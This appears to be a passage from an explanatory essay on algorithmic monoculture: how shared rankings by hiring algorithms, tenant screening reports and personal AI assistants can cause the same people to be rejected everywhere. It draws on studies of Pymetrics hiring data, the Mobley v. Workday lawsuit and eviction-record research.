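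Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for two firms that each hire one candidate. However accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, they make worse hires on average than if neither did. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone's journey.

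The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list. A firm that hires second then does better with its own independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. The other is that a less accurate choice by the first firm helps the second by leaving it better candidates.

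These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors but not in all. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another model, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better using its rival's list than an equally accurate one of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan also calculate modest losses. In an example with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less, and in one with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

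*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The guarantee requires each source to be more likely right than wrong about which of any two candidates is better. An assistant that reliably ranks honest people like Terry below worse correspondents does not meet that requirement. If sources can be systematically wrong, the loss can be much greater, and without a limit on how wrong they are, there is no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the firms' total, so it could hold even if the same good candidate lost out every time.

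With many firms, independent judgment can have a much larger advantage. Under polyculture in Peng and Garg's model, an applicant gets a job if the highest of all the firms' estimates clears the cutoff. Suppose a single estimate would put Bob above Alice, the better candidate, a quarter of the time. As more firms make estimates, the chance that Bob's highest score beats Alice's highest shrinks towards zero. The market ends up hiring almost exactly the best applicants even though no single firm judges well, which is a version of the wisdom of crowds. Under monoculture, Alice's risk of a bad score stays the same however many firms there are. Monoculture leaves as many people without jobs as polyculture does, but more of them are people whom well-informed firms would have hired.

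The result depends on very large errors being rare. If they are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and polyculture approaches a lottery. The result also depends on firms making independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible for both people and algorithms. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about .65 between different models' errors in rating résumés, which supports this view, though errors in the human ratings may explain part of the correlation.

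Hedden and Raghavan add that one algorithm could provide the benefits of many by combining them into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired slightly better candidates than firms that judged independently, and both did better than firms that shared a single estimate. They doubt that this is always practical, since an ensemble of hiring managers would still need every manager's opinion.

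Asking five language models about the same enquirer would be easier, but the benefit would be smaller than in the simulations. If the models' errors have a correlation of .65, averaging five of them reduces the typical error by only about 15%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. And if every landlord uses the same ensemble, they all get the same verdict on a person, so there are fewer mistakes but each one still affects that person's enquiries to every landlord.

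Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling the objection that monoculture can hinder learning. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, an unlucky start can put people off the better option for good, whereas some groups will probably keep trying it if each group keeps its own record. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate records are more likely to reveal which option is better.

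Large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some lower-rated results to learn about them. A personal assistant has less reason to do this, because its user would suffer if the experiment went badly. When Anne's assistant throws Terry's letter away, it loses its chance to find out that he was honest.

### When flats stay empty

The fixed-places argument depends on the places being filled, which may not happen quickly. If ten landlords each have time for one viewing and their assistants all recommend the same enquirer, at least nine of the flats stay empty while people who would have taken them keep looking.

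Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study this kind of congestion among firms that all see the same scores. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of applicants, firms that interview the top scorers fill far fewer jobs than firms that take their competitors into account. With ten firms, the difference in jobs filled approaches a factor of ten. A firm that considers its competitors might interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but skip the second, where applicants wouldn't be good enough to justify the competition for them. If every firm reasons this way, the result is almost as good as a central planner could achieve.

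To do this, however, a firm has to know how many others want the same person. Baek and colleagues show that a firm could need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own history, and a landlord who lets one flat a year will never have that many. The company behind a shared algorithm could supply the information. Another option is a central matching procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that, in experiments with language-model agents, such procedures generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation.

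For flats, the harm will often be delay, because the favourite can live in only one of them and the other nine landlords then move down their lists. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of a freight market, suggests that this kind of feedback matters. The agents' choices were extremely alike on the first day, but whether the consensus lasted depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. Nothing similar happens with letters, because a correspondent whom everyone answers doesn't drop out and leave room for Terry.

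### A flat, a reply, a friendship and a marriage

Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument depends on the number of places. If every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under polyculture. They set that case aside for employment because they see no evidence that varied algorithms would create jobs. They also say the argument fails for film awards, because every festival can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

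Much of what people want from strangers, including replies, introductions and invitations, is open-ended in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people each write to ten strangers, who answer 80% of letters. The writers get about 8,000 replies in total whether or not the strangers agree about whom to answer. If the strangers decide independently, practically everyone gets several replies, but if they all make the same decision about each writer, 800 people get ten replies each and 200 get none. Shared decisions leave people worse off overall because a person's first reply is usually worth much more than their tenth.

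The vacant flat fits the fixed-places argument best. Only one household can have it, and every empty month costs the landlord rent, so he has a reason to lower his standards until somebody moves in. If his assistant rates one enquirer poorly, another gets the flat. But a cautious landlord may prefer an empty month to a tenant his assistant rates as risky. If many landlords do that, their shared refusals leave more people without a home.

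When Anne's assistant discards Terry's letter, by contrast, nobody else gets the reply he would have had. The argument would apply only if Anne set aside a fixed amount of time for strangers and always used it, for instance by answering the top five letters on her list. Then, if Terry's letter were discarded, the sixth writer would get a reply instead. An assistant that discards whatever looks suspicious doesn't have a set number of letters to pass on.

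A friendship takes more time than a reply, and someone with two free evenings a week can't befriend everybody. But people don't have a fixed number of friendships to fill, and they may stay home if their assistant finds nobody suitable. If ten assistants advise against meeting the same newcomer, some of the ten users will see other people instead and some will see nobody. Other people therefore gain only part of the company the newcomer loses, and the users may be lonelier too.

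The number of marriages isn't fixed, because people can stay single. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Chinese marriage market in which language-model agents judged the potential partners they met. Each agent had a minimum standard, and a couple formed only if each met the other's standard and improved on any current partner. The main experiment had 50 men and 50 women. With equal numbers, everyone could marry if they all preferred any spouse to none, and a shared ranking would only change who marries whom. But when people have minimum standards, a model that puts one man below every woman's minimum leaves him single. It may also leave single a woman who would have been happy with him.

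Competition might spread the refusals out again. Hedden and Raghavan expect this with film awards, because viewers would lose interest in a festival that always repeated the last one's choice. But private users have no audience to keep, and Anne gains nothing by answering a letter just because her brother ignored one like it. Models may also fail to diverge even when they would benefit. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which language models remained as similar as before in games that rewarded being different, while human players diverged.

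### Shut out of several things at once

A person can also lose out in several parts of life, even when the number of places in each is fixed. Suppose that housing, work and dating each leave out 10% of people. If the three are independent, 0.1% of people miss out on all of them, compared with 10% if a single ranking governs all three. Among 1,000 people there are 300 exclusions in both cases, but under independence they are spread over 271 people, 243 of whom miss out on only one thing, while under a single ranking they all fall on the same 100 people.

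The second result would require one model to rank people alike for all three purposes, and some evidence suggests that it might tend to. People's impression of one quality often affects their judgment of other qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) reports one in models that read images. It asked them to choose between pairs of opposite traits, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy, for pictures of people. Beautifying the picture made a statistically significant difference for about 93% of the pairs, almost always in favour of the positive trait. An assistant that sees profile pictures could therefore favour attractive people in both dating and renting. A statistically significant difference can be small, though, and a landlord's assistant will usually have better evidence than a photograph.

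Halo effects in text may be modest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined models that gave essays separate marks for several qualities. After allowing for the essays' general quality, the average correlation between the marks was .264, ranging from .15 to .49 across models. Such figures depend heavily on how they are calculated, and marking one essay is very different from judging someone as a tenant and as a date. But if scores for housing, work and dating followed bell curves with a correlation of .264, roughly 0.6% of people would miss out on all three, compared with about 0.1% if the scores were independent and 10% if they were perfectly correlated.

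Other evidence counts against a single ranking. The models that Lerman and Dover tested weighed competence, integrity and kindness separately, and these traits matter differently in an employee and a friend. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built on one model would fail the same people at different tasks, and found mixed results. A model might pass over Theo, the reserved character in the likability experiment, as a friend and still rank him highly as a tenant.

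A damaging web page about someone is more likely to affect every part of their life than a model's preferences are. If a landlord's assistant and a dating assistant both found the false post about Terry pestering bereaved families, each would have a reason to reject him.

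## Evidence from hiring algorithms

To check such calculations against real decisions, researchers need records of how several employers judged the same person. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records, kept by the hiring vendor Pymetrics, for their 2026 study. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't alter or veto their findings.

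### From games to recommendations

Employers that used Pymetrics sent applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games, which Pymetrics designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. It trained its models for particular employers, and one model could serve several positions, so 555 models covered all 1,746 positions. Each model learned to distinguish at least 50 people who already did that kind of job for the employer from a random selection of players in Pymetrics's database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. A high score meant that an applicant played like the current staff, which did not necessarily mean that they would do the job well.

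On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

### Applicants whom no model recommended

Pymetrics applicants applied for different positions, so each person's baseline of independence has to use the rates of the positions they chose. If those k positions recommend shares s₁, s₂ and so on of their applicants, and decide independently, the chance that none of them recommends a given person is

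(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

For four positions with recommendation rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the formula gives a 3.6% chance that an applicant is rejected for all four. The formula is one part of the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in independent trials with different success rates. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the chance of rejection for every position for each applicant, averaged the results over everyone who had made the same number of applications, and compared the average with the actual outcomes.

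Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The true rate expected by chance differs somewhat because some positions were stricter than others, but the observed rate was significantly higher for every number of applications.

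The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people. That is far too many for chance to explain, but too few to give a precise rate. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between two verdicts would roughly reproduce both figures. The models' verdicts were therefore far from independent, though still closer to independence than to unanimity.

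Few of these people had faced the same model at two employers. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer, which linked 142 pairs of employers. The very few applicants who applied to two employers for jobs with the same model got identical scores. Only employers that shared a model would see the same score, though Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, published in Fortune, as if any two Pymetrics customers would. Most of the excess probably came from different models using the same stored game results, since twelve of the games were common to all positions.

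### A thousand applicants and 495 models

Software can easily judge a thousand extra people in exactly the way it judged the others, which a human recruiter cannot do. At the researchers' request, Pymetrics ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through its models, and 939 of them received scores from all 495 models that it could still apply. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least one model, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52, or 11% of the total.

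By this test, Pymetrics did not exclude anyone completely. However, 52 favourable models are little help to an applicant who doesn't know which they are. If that person had picked ten of the 495 models at random, the chance that none recommended them would have been about one in three. With 25 models, it would still have been about 6%.

People don't choose jobs at random, so Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. Each person could apply for any job whose model shared at least one real applicant with a model that had actually assessed that person. An accountant, for example, would mostly apply for jobs that other accountants had applied for. The average applicant could then be assessed by 145 models, compared with 1.23 in reality. It took 25 applications for the share of people without a recommendation to fall below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the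 models had decided independently. A recommendation only put an applicant in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview would have taken even more applications.

### Racial gaps that the average hid

US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Such a finding can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

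With all positions pooled, Pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. They found an adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. If Pymetrics had recommended both groups for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 did, so the true numbers are probably higher.

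Pooling hid these gaps mainly by diluting them. If a quarter of a group's applications go to positions where its members are recommended at 60% of the top group's rate, and the rest go to positions with no gap, the pooled ratio is 0.90, as it was for Pymetrics's Black applicants. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. Cancelling probably mattered less here, since only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

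New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool all of it. Pymetrics would have scored well above the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact in an audit that pooled data this way.

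The cause of the gaps is uncertain. The models did not receive applicants' names, races or ages, and Pymetrics tried to remove racial gaps from each model before using it. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, who co-led the study, guesses that some behaviour in the games stands in for race. One game has players pop balloons to measure their willingness to take risks, and people close to poverty may have good reason to be more careful than richer people. Bana adds that the models were trained on the play of staff who were probably not very diverse, and stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

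### A comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether employers without a common vendor also tend to reject the same people. They used data from an experiment that Kline, Rose and Walters describe in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The companies tried to contact 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names.

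Kline and colleagues generally didn't send the same résumé to several companies. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated two applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group, level of education, and any clubs and pronouns listed. They then counted the composite people whom no company had contacted.

| Applications | Composite people | Expected with no contact | Observed with no contact |
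|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Across all numbers of applications, a statistical test found no significant departure from independence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the Pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because nearly everything that might make real employers favour or reject the same person changed from one fictitious application to the next. For each application, Kline and colleagues drew a new high school near the job and a new history of two or three local jobs. When an employer set a personality test, they filled in answers chosen to pass, so their data could not have included an applicant like Kyle Behm, who failed such tests.

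The traits that stayed the same had little effect. Race had the largest average effect of the legally protected traits tested, and a gap of 2.1 percentage points between two groups of equal size would by itself create a correlation of only about 0.0006 between two companies' decisions, which is too small for an analysis of this size to distinguish from zero. The experiment confirms that the baseline formula works when decisions about a person are unrelated. It can't show how often unconnected employers reject the same real applicants, because real applicants bring the same work history to every employer, and recruiters with no software in common would presumably agree about much of it.

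### Real differences or shared mistakes

The baseline of independence assumes that all applicants are equally likely to be rejected. Suppose instead that half of them suit most of the jobs on offer and each employer rejects them 17% of the time, while each employer rejects the other half 67% of the time. Even if employers make every decision independently within those groups, about 10% of people who apply for four jobs will be rejected from all four. That matches the Pymetrics figure without any shared error. To match the 4% of people rejected from all ten jobs they applied for, some applicants would need even worse prospects, but that isn't implausible.

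The same problem affects studies of language models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard answers that Kim and colleagues had used to measure shared errors. Kim's baseline did not account for differences in question difficulty, but two models may both fail a question only because it is hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

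But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a question that every model misses because of a shared flaw looks hard. When they examined only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost disappeared. It returned as they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, models still clustered by developer after the adjustment, which is good evidence of some real monoculture. The Helm results could be read either way.

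In the Pymetrics data, the models judged applicants rather than answering questions. Every verdict came from one vendor's models using one set of games, so the data can't distinguish applicants whose game results misrepresented them from applicants who suited few of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no other measure of how good the applicants were, so the excess could be any mixture of sound judgment and shared error. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of score and see how they do, which would help to settle this. If low scorers worked as well as the rest, the models' agreement about them would have been shared error.

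The study has other limits. Most people (84%) applied for only one Pymetrics position, so their records can't show any pattern across employers, and the minority who applied for several may be unusual. The models were simple classifiers of game results, not language models, and other vendors' tools may behave differently.

Bommasani and colleagues also didn't know whom the employers hired. They cite research on hiring with fewer applicants in which people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time. If Pymetrics's customers had shortlisted 18% of the applications it didn't recommend, only about one in seven of the people with ten failures would have missed every shortlist. The actual share was probably much lower, because each job drew thousands of applications. Employers also turned down many people whom Pymetrics had recommended, which would raise the number rejected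 everywhere.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit may bring out evidence about Workday, a much larger vendor. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, some of which sorts job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally let other people join his age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants.

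So far, the rulings have mostly concerned who may sue and under which laws. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. The court has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or even that it scored most of the people who have joined the suit. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

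Some of Workday's arguments bear on monoculture as well as discrimination. Workday says two different companies built the three features in dispute, using different training data, and each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. If so, two employers that use Workday may have little in common beyond the application form, and counting a vendor's customers would greatly overstate how many of them judge applicants alike.

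Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison does not give the rate of either outcome for each group of employers. Most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so applicants would have had plenty of both from each group even if the features had made rejection much more likely. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to say whether the software had caused the rejections.

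### From job applicants to people who write letters

The lesson about averages applies almost unchanged to personal assistants. An assistant sorts mail, screens calls, ranks prospective tenants and picks tradespeople. A developer that pooled these tasks in a bias test could find little bias on average even if the assistant consistently ranked one group last for flats. Developers would have to test each kind of decision separately.

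AI assistants given the same input should also tend to reach the same result. Pymetrics's models differed from one another but still tended to fail the same people because they all relied on the same games. Similarly, a woman who sends one letter to thirty landlords gives their thirty assistants the same material to judge. She can rewrite the letter after a week without replies, whereas Pymetrics applicants had to wait 330 days to play the games again. But she may never suspect that the wording was the problem, while the applicants knew they had taken a test.

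The rates don't apply directly to assistants, and it isn't clear whether assistants' rates would be higher or lower. Pymetrics trained hundreds of models on many different sets of employees, and that variety is probably why everyone in the sample had at least one model that would recommend them. Landlords who use the same few general-purpose models get much less variety, though their own instructions add some. Randomness may add a little more. Pymetrics's models always gave the same score for the same gameplay, whereas Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that one algorithm could score identical CVs differently each time.

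A shortlist is also much stricter than Pymetrics's pass mark. A landlord who sees the top five of forty enquiries turns down 87.5% of them. If ten landlords did this independently, about 26% of people would still be refused by all ten. Agreement between assistants would therefore account for a smaller share of the refusals than it did at Pymetrics, and the number of flats would limit how much that agreement could add.

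The simulation would be easier to repeat than the rest of the study because it doesn't require tracking anyone through private inboxes. A company that runs an assistant could write a thousand realistic enquiries, have the assistant rank them using the actual instructions of several hundred consenting landlords, and count the enquirers who made no shortlist.

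## Tenant screening

The repeated rejections at Pymetrics probably came from game results that its models shared. American landlords share an older kind of data, court records. When a landlord sues to evict a tenant, the case creates a public record, which data companies copy and sell to other landlords for years. Each landlord decides independently, and usually lawfully, but the same record can count against the tenant at every flat she applies for.

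### From the court to the next landlord

Suppose Dana, a tenant in Chicago, is late with her April rent. Her landlord files an eviction case in the first week of the month. She pays the rent and a late fee, the judge dismisses the case in May, and she never has to move.

Many eviction cases don't end in an eviction. US landlords file about 3.6 million cases a year, according to an estimate cited by Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) in *The “Scarlet E”*. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, only about a quarter of the cases filed between 2000 and 2016 ended with the sheriff enforcing an eviction. In Washington, D.C., courts dismissed 69% of the cases filed over unpaid rent in 2018, and only 5.5% ended in a forced removal, according to Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022). *Which Information Matters* (So, 2022) cites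 research showing that some landlords use the threat of eviction to collect rent and late fees rather than to remove the tenant, since an eviction leaves them with an empty flat.

Dana's case becomes public when her landlord files it, and in most places it would stay public even if she won. Data brokers copy such records from court websites and sell them to tenant screening companies, of which the US has about 2,000. When Dana applies for another flat, its landlord orders a report from one of these companies, often paying with her application fee. The report typically combines her credit history with any eviction and criminal records the company has found, and may add a risk score or a recommendation.

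A tenant's screening report probably won't mention the months when she paid on time. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cited industry estimates that the consumer reporting system covers the rent payments of only about 2% of renters.

### Where errors enter

A company can make its first error when it decides which records belong to Dana. Eviction files generally give a tenant's name and address but no unique identifier, such as a Social Security number. If the company matches by name alone, it may attach other people's cases to her. If 20 other people in the county share her name and each has a 10% chance of having an eviction case on file, the chance that at least one of them does is 88%. Urban Institute's *Opening the “Black Box” of Tenant Screening* (2025) found that tenants' overall risk profiles depend heavily on subjective decisions about which cases belong to whom.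 The danger is greater for Hispanic, Black and Asian renters, according to RISMedia (2021), partly because surnames vary less in these groups.

Tenants' records can also omit the outcome of a case. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states and found that an average of 22% were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. Screening companies can leave out more information. Some of the 25 sample reports that So collected from 20 companies had no field for the type of case or its result. One listed a sum of money without showing whether the landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered the tenant to pay it.

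Even an accurate report can mislead, because a landlord may read "eviction case filed" as "evicted". Some reports don't give the landlord enough detail to tell the difference. According to Shelterforce, the large data company CoreLogic sold reports that concluded only "disqualifying records found".

There is no good estimate of how often screening reports contain errors. The CFPB analysed more than 24,000 complaints about tenant background checks, over 16,000 of them about incorrect information. The complaints show what goes wrong but not how often, because people with accurate reports have little reason to complain. Porton and colleagues' 22% figure applies to court records before a screening company has handled them. Credit reports are only one part of a screening report. A federal study in 2013 found that about one in five Americans had an error on at least one credit report from the three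 main bureaus, according to The Real Deal's *The problem with tenant screening reports* (2022). An industry group had put the rate below 3%.

Consulting several companies doesn't necessarily limit the damage from a single mistake. Mortgage lenders usually get a score from each of the three credit bureaus and use the middle one, but The Real Deal reports that the same mistake often appears at more than one bureau because most big companies send their information to all three. Similarly, ten landlords who use ten screening companies may all be relying on one clerk's entry.

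### From registries to scores

Harvey Saltz, a former deputy district attorney, ran one of the early registries, the U.D. Registry in Los Angeles. It was named after "unlawful detainer", the legal term for an eviction case in California. By 1987 it had been in business for ten years and had records on more than a million tenants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Coalition Sues Firm on Blacklisting of Renters* (1987). The records came from court filings and subscribing landlords, and the registry's reports could include complaints about loud stereos and barking dogs.

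Nine tenants sued the registry that year. One of them, Alice Arias, said that she had lost a place in subsidised housing because of its report and that she and her two children had then become homeless. The main dispute was over cases that had ended without a trial. The tenants' lawyers argued that a dismissal counted as a win for the tenant, so the registry had to remove the case. Saltz replied that a series of dismissed cases might still indicate a troublesome tenant. In 1989 a judge ordered the registry to stop reporting dismissed and withdrawn cases, and Saltz said he would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Upholds Tenants’ Claim*.

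Saltz had a point, since a tenant sued over rent by three landlords may well be riskier than one who has never been sued. But a filing record also depends on how readily the landlords sue. Two tenants who each pay a week late four times a year will have very different records if only one has a landlord who files every time.

In New York, tenants called housing-court records the "tenant blacklist". The state's courts sold the data to screening companies, and a case could count against tenants who had won it. Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* says that screening reports include even cases that renters brought against landlords for breaking the law. New York's Housing Stability and Tenant Protection Act of 2019 stopped the courts from selling the data and barred landlords from refusing people because of past or pending housing cases. If a landlord checks these records and then refuses the applicant,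 the law presumes that the records were the reason unless the landlord can show another. Showing another reason may not be difficult in a city where most flats attract several applicants. According to research cited by So, landlords elsewhere often tell people that someone better qualified applied.

Screening reports have become shorter. According to the CFPB, corporate landlords use a single algorithmic score instead of the fuller judgment that smaller landlords used to make. Small landlords get scores too. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed 400 Californian landlords, and almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* says that landlords sometimes see nothing else.

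### How landlords read the reports

To test how much the form of a report matters, So used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to recruit 209 people who said they were renting out property. Each participant judged 25 invented applicants, and could accept each one, accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent, or refuse. Five applicants had clean records, ten had an eviction record and ten had a criminal record. So hid the applicants' names and gave them all "fair" credit.

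The report came in three versions. One showed only that a record existed, another gave the details of the case, and the third showed a risk score with a link to the details. The acceptance rates below, calculated from So's regression estimates, include applicants whom landlords accepted with a deposit.

| What the report showed | Filing that was dismissed, settled or unresolved | Eviction ordered by a court |
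|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 74% | 73% |
| Details of the case | 74% | 68% |
| A risk score, with details behind a link | 65% | 42% |

Landlords accepted applicants with clean records 92–95% of the time. A dismissed eviction case lowered that rate by about 20 percentage points, and telling the landlord that the case had been dismissed didn't help. So's study found no statistically significant difference between filings and completed evictions when landlords saw the details but no score.

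The scores had a larger effect, although they contained no new information. To assign them, So had simply labelled every filing "mid" risk and every court-ordered eviction "high". He interprets the result as automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when better information is available. Landlords may also have reasonably assumed that the score reflected information they couldn't see. Either way, if real landlords react similarly, a screening company that changes how it labels dismissed cases could change the decisions of thousands of landlords at once.

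When So asked the landlords to explain their decisions, about half of those whose answers he analysed described a blanket policy on eviction records. One wrote that "it doesn't matter how long ago or how the case was disposed". These answers are hard to reconcile with their choices, since they refused only about a quarter to a third of applicants with a filing. Some may have applied their policy by asking for a deposit instead of refusing the applicant.

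The decisions were hypothetical, and So could not verify that the participants were landlords. Most participants (87%) said they managed fewer than ten homes, so the results provide little evidence about large companies. They are more relevant to personal assistants, because small landlords are the most likely to paste forty enquiries into a chatbot.

A 26% refusal rate would not by itself shut Dana out. If ten landlords each refused her at that rate and decided independently, the chance of all ten refusing her would be about one in 700,000. But the landlords in So's study could accept every applicant, as could the models that answered one email request at a time. A landlord with one flat can turn Dana down just because someone else's report is clean. According to an account in The Real Deal, landlords in a competitive market who see anything negative "just say, 'Next applicant.'"

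### Separating the record from the tenant's circumstances

It is hard to tell how much harm an eviction record itself does. *Eviction Records Follow People Around for Years. This Isn’t Fair* (rkaufman, 2021), an opinion piece on the planning site Planetizen, describes a postal worker, given the pseudonym Jessica, who had never been evicted but had five filings against her, all withdrawn or satisfied. The first three places she applied to refused her. The filings may have been the reason, but the landlords might have refused her anyway if she also had a low income or poor credit. Tenants' credit scores tend to fall sharply before a landlord files, so landlords would have other reasons to refuse most people with an eviction record.

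Liao and colleagues found a way to separate the two. During the pandemic, Illinois sealed eviction cases, hiding them from the public. The policy ended on April 1, 2022, so a tenant whose landlord filed in March had a sealed record, while one whose landlord filed in April usually had a public one. The researchers compared tenants with cases from the four months on either side of that date, using address histories they found for 4,144 people, about a quarter of those they looked for.

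Tenants in the public group were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year, from a base of 29%. They were also 3.1 points more likely to be "doubled up" (living in a home where somebody else already lived), from a base of 19%. This would make sense if tenants with public records found it harder to get a lease and moved in with relatives or friends. There was no detectable effect on their use of homeless services, and the estimates for credit and debt were too imprecise to draw many conclusions from.

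The season may explain part of the difference, because people move more easily in summer than in winter. When the researchers subtracted the seasonal pattern of 2016–2018, the effect fell to 2.2 points for moving and 1.3 points for doubling up, and neither was statistically significant. The true effect on doubling up could be zero or as high as about 4 points. Liao and colleagues conclude that the effects are much smaller than advocates and news reports suggest.

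The study is the best evidence available, but it measured where people lived, not how many landlords refused them. A tenant who gets eight refusals before finding a flat would look the same in the address data as one who gets none. Some people may also benefit more than the average suggests. Hiding one more filing may change little for a tenant who already has poor credit and older court cases. Liao and colleagues suggest that someone with a single filing and fairly steady credit, like Dana, might benefit much more.

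### The right to see and correct the file

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives tenants some protection against inaccurate or outdated records. A landlord who rejects an applicant or asks for a larger deposit because of a screening report must tell the applicant and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the company must investigate, normally within 30 days. Companies must also follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible and leave out most negative items after seven years, though criminal convictions can stay indefinitely.

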